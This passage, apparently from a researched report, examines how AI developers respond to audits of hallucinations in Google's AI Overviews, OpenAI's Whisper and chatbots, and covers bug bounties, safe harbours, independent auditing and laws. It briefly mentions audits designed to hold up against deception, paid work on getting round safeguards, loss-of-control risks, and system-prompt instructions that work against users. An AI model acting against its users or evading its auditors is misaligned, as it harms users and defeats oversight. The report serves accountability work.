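Google removed the liver test summaries in January 2026, days after the Guardian's reporting. It has not confirmed why, saying it does not comment on individual removals, but the pattern of removals makes the reporting by far the most likely cause.

Google removed the AI Overviews for the question that the Guardian had publicised and for close variants, including one that it removed only after press reports had pointed it out. It left in place other health summaries that the Guardian had criticised, including some about cancer. Google therefore seems to have removed individual summaries rather than made a general improvement to AI Overviews, which should have affected many similar questions at once.

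The same pattern is evidence against a broad repair. An auditor could have checked for one by asking about kidney, thyroid and cholesterol tests before and after the Guardian's report. If the later summaries had added the missing caveats about age and sex, that would have suggested Google fixed more than the published examples. If the summaries had stayed the same, readers asking about those tests would have been no better off.

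Developers give only a general reply to many press reports. The Independent reported that when Which? published its tests of financial and legal advice, Google pointed to Gemini's reminders to double-check answers, and Microsoft encouraged people to verify what Copilot told them. Neither company's statement included a promise to correct a particular error. After Forum AI's audit of news answers, Anthropic asked to see the data, but the other three developers did not comment to the news agency whose report ran in The Straits Times.

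Campbell Brown, Forum AI's chief executive, hopes such audits will lead companies to give news the same priority as mathematics and programming. Companies could do this without responding to any specific complaint. The audits' influence would also be hard to detect from outside, because a developer might never mention that an audit led it to spend more on news accuracy.

### The Whisper retest

Whisper is OpenAI's speech recognition model. Its hallucinations are phrases in a transcript that nobody said in the recording. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for them in Whisper's transcripts of speech by people with aphasia, a disorder that affects speech and language, and by a control group.

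Keshwani gives the total as 13,140 audio segments, averaging ten seconds each, in reading notes that share the paper's title, *Careless Whisper*. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, according to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). Of these inventions, 38 percent were harmful, for example because they described violence or falsely implied authority. Inventions were more common in the transcripts of speakers who paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do.

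Koenecke and colleagues retested Whisper after OpenAI updated it and found fewer hallucinations. The paper reports the retest, so its publication cannot have prompted the update. OpenAI could have been responding to the findings only if it had learned of them before publication, and it had other reasons to improve a widely used product.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the update. Keshwani notes that the hallucinations varied greatly from run to run. The researchers had identified 187 problematic segments. If an unchanged model hallucinated on each half the time, one rerun would produce about 94 hallucinations, and the model would seem to have improved by half. Anyone can download Whisper's weights, so an auditor can avoid this problem by running the old and new versions several times each on a fresh set of recordings.

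The comparison with Google has a similar bias. A blog post by Bjarnason quotes the paper's finding that two Google speech systems, tested in April and December 2023, produced no comparable hallucinations on the 187 segments. This is strong evidence that Google's systems didn't have Whisper's problem with those recordings. But the researchers had picked the segments because Whisper failed on them, so the result doesn't show how often Google's systems failed on other recordings.

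Later tests suggest that the underlying weakness remained. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues gave Whisper audio that contained no speech. The large-v3 version, which OpenAI released in November 2023, invented text for 86.88 percent of it. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 1 percent, which came from recordings that were mostly speech. OpenAI may also protect its own transcription service with software that the downloadable model lacks.

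Outsiders have built their own fixes. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activations as it ran, which cut the hallucination rate on audio without speech to 27.33 percent but made transcripts of real speech slightly less accurate. Koenecke and colleagues' audit was useful to engineers outside OpenAI. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified model that produced no harmful hallucinations on the segments the audit had identified. This model repeated words in a loop on ten recordings, which its developers fixed by deleting any word or part of a word shorter than 50 milliseconds.

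Such repairs don't reach everyone who uses Whisper. Fortune (2024) reported that people had downloaded one recent version more than 4.2 million times in a month, and that call centres and voice assistants used the model. Each company that runs its own copy has to install a repair itself. Developers have also trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, and those models may have learned the same errors.

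### Regulators and courts

Regulators and courts can require a company to respond only if the error breaks a law. People can demand that a company correct false personal data about them, although a decision can take a long time, as it has with noyb's complaints. They have no equivalent right to correct errors about, for example, a museum's opening hours.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews. Android Authority (2026) reported that the publishers involved had found overviews describing their businesses as scams, a claim no other source supported. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements, unlike ordinary search results, which point to what other people have written.

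According to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*, the judges also reasoned that the summaries would be much less useful if readers had to check every source themselves. That reasoning weakens the common defence that the company warned users about mistakes. Google said it was reviewing the decision and stressed that it was not final. Even if the ruling stands, it concerns damaging claims about businesses, whereas most factual errors harm nobody's reputation.

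A court may also hold the company that uses a model responsible instead of its developer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot invented a refund rule. The tribunal found the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Such a ruling gives businesses a reason to test the chatbots they buy, and perhaps to demand better ones, but it doesn't require the model's developer to change anything.

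### Standard reports and protection for testers

Software companies have had procedures for handling reports from outside security researchers for decades. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed adapting these procedures to AI. They want standard reports for flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a way to pass a report to every company the flaw affects.

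A standard report would contain what a developer needs to reproduce the flaw. For the museum error, that would include the product, the displayed model name, the date, the exact question and the full answer. The tester should also give the museum's price list and say how many attempts failed, such as seven out of 20. These details would have prevented some of the disputes that followed the audits by Full Fact and Forum AI.

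A call centre that runs its own copy of Whisper needs to know about the phrases the model invents as much as OpenAI does, but it might never hear about a problem reported privately to OpenAI. A shared database could alert both, provided that someone pays to maintain it and filters out mistaken reports.

Longpre and colleagues also want companies to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend testers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. This would help an auditor whose hundreds of leading questions might look like abuse. Companies could still set limits, for example by forbidding testers to read other users' data or disrupt the service.

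Procedures for disclosing security vulnerabilities need some changes to work for hallucinations. Researchers normally keep a software vulnerability secret until the company has fixed it, because publication could help attackers. But publishing a factual correction can help users immediately, especially if chatbots can find it. A short delay is still useful when the company needs to check whether the auditor is right, but a long embargo would often do more harm than good.

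Developers have adopted parts of this system, mostly for security and dangerous misuse. In 2023, OpenAI opened a bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws, but excluded hallucinations. Google started one for its AI products in October 2025 and directed complaints about generated content to the products' feedback buttons. Anthropic has paid testers for finding general ways around its safeguards.

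OpenAI and Anthropic promise legal protection to security researchers who follow their disclosure rules. Because the promise is limited to security research, it may not protect someone who tests whether a chatbot correctly states the current allowance for asylum seekers. That auditor also has no bounty to claim and no public reference number for tracking the report.

Companies have practical reasons to leave factual errors out of bug bounties. A popular chatbot makes so many that paying for each would attract too many trivial reports. A company could instead accept only errors that recur and could cause harm, and group those with the same cause. It could also publish what it did about each group, which would help outsiders tell whether a report prompted a repair or merely came before it.

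### Auditors with deeper access

Even with better reporting, auditors would lack the logs and records they need to diagnose errors or measure how common they are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes giving independent auditors secure access to confidential information at the companies that build the most advanced models. The auditors would verify the companies' safety and security claims and judge their practices against standards.

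The paper defines four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. A Level 1 audit covers particular systems within a limited time. At Level 4, auditors continuously verify the company's conduct, using methods intended to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Higher levels require more access and rely less on the company's own claims.

This kind of audit could cover hallucinations if a company made accuracy part of its safety claims. An auditor could then have people recheck the grader's verdicts on a random sample of conversations, instead of relying on the company's published error rates. But the proposal is mainly about safety and security, so a high assurance level would not necessarily mean that anyone had checked the accuracy of a chatbot's everyday answers.

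In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both pledges are voluntary. They came out of a debate about how fast to develop more powerful AI, so the evaluators will probably not focus mainly on ordinary factual errors.

People disagree about whether an embedded evaluator can be independent. The head of Microsoft AI told the BBC that auditors should have access to companies' systems and report to outsiders, but should not be embedded in the companies, and Full Fact agrees. An embedded evaluator can see problems early and question the engineers, but the company may control the evaluator's access, pay or permission to publish. The evaluator would be more credible if someone else paid the salary and the company could not veto the findings.

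System prompts can cause errors that outsiders can't diagnose. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers submit these prompts to independent reviewers before release, under a confidentiality agreement. Prompts that met the standard could receive a public certificate, and the developers of those that failed would get a list of changes to make.

Lin and colleagues tested their criteria on 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial products. About 40 percent of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. Truthfulness is one of the eight subjects in the review, so the proposal applies to ordinary hallucinations. But the reviewers would count an instruction like "NEVER lie or make things up" as protective whether or not the model obeyed it. They would need to test the product with and without the instruction to find out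 whether it reduced errors.

Laws on advanced AI focus on severe risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how much they used outside evaluators to assess them. As passed, it does not require an independent audit. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons or cyberattacks. This definition does not cover a hallucination such as a wrong answer about a blood test.

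The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models to check whether a developer is complying with the law or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model through an API or to its source code. The accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models in many cases. The risks it singles out include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but not ordinary factual mistakes.

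Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest online platforms and search engines, including Google Search, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors check whether the company has assessed and reduced systemic risks, including risks to public health and civic debate. Because AI Overviews are part of Google Search, an auditor could examine how Google finds and handles false health summaries. But the law sets no maximum error rate, and a company could pass without anyone checking a representative sample of its summaries.
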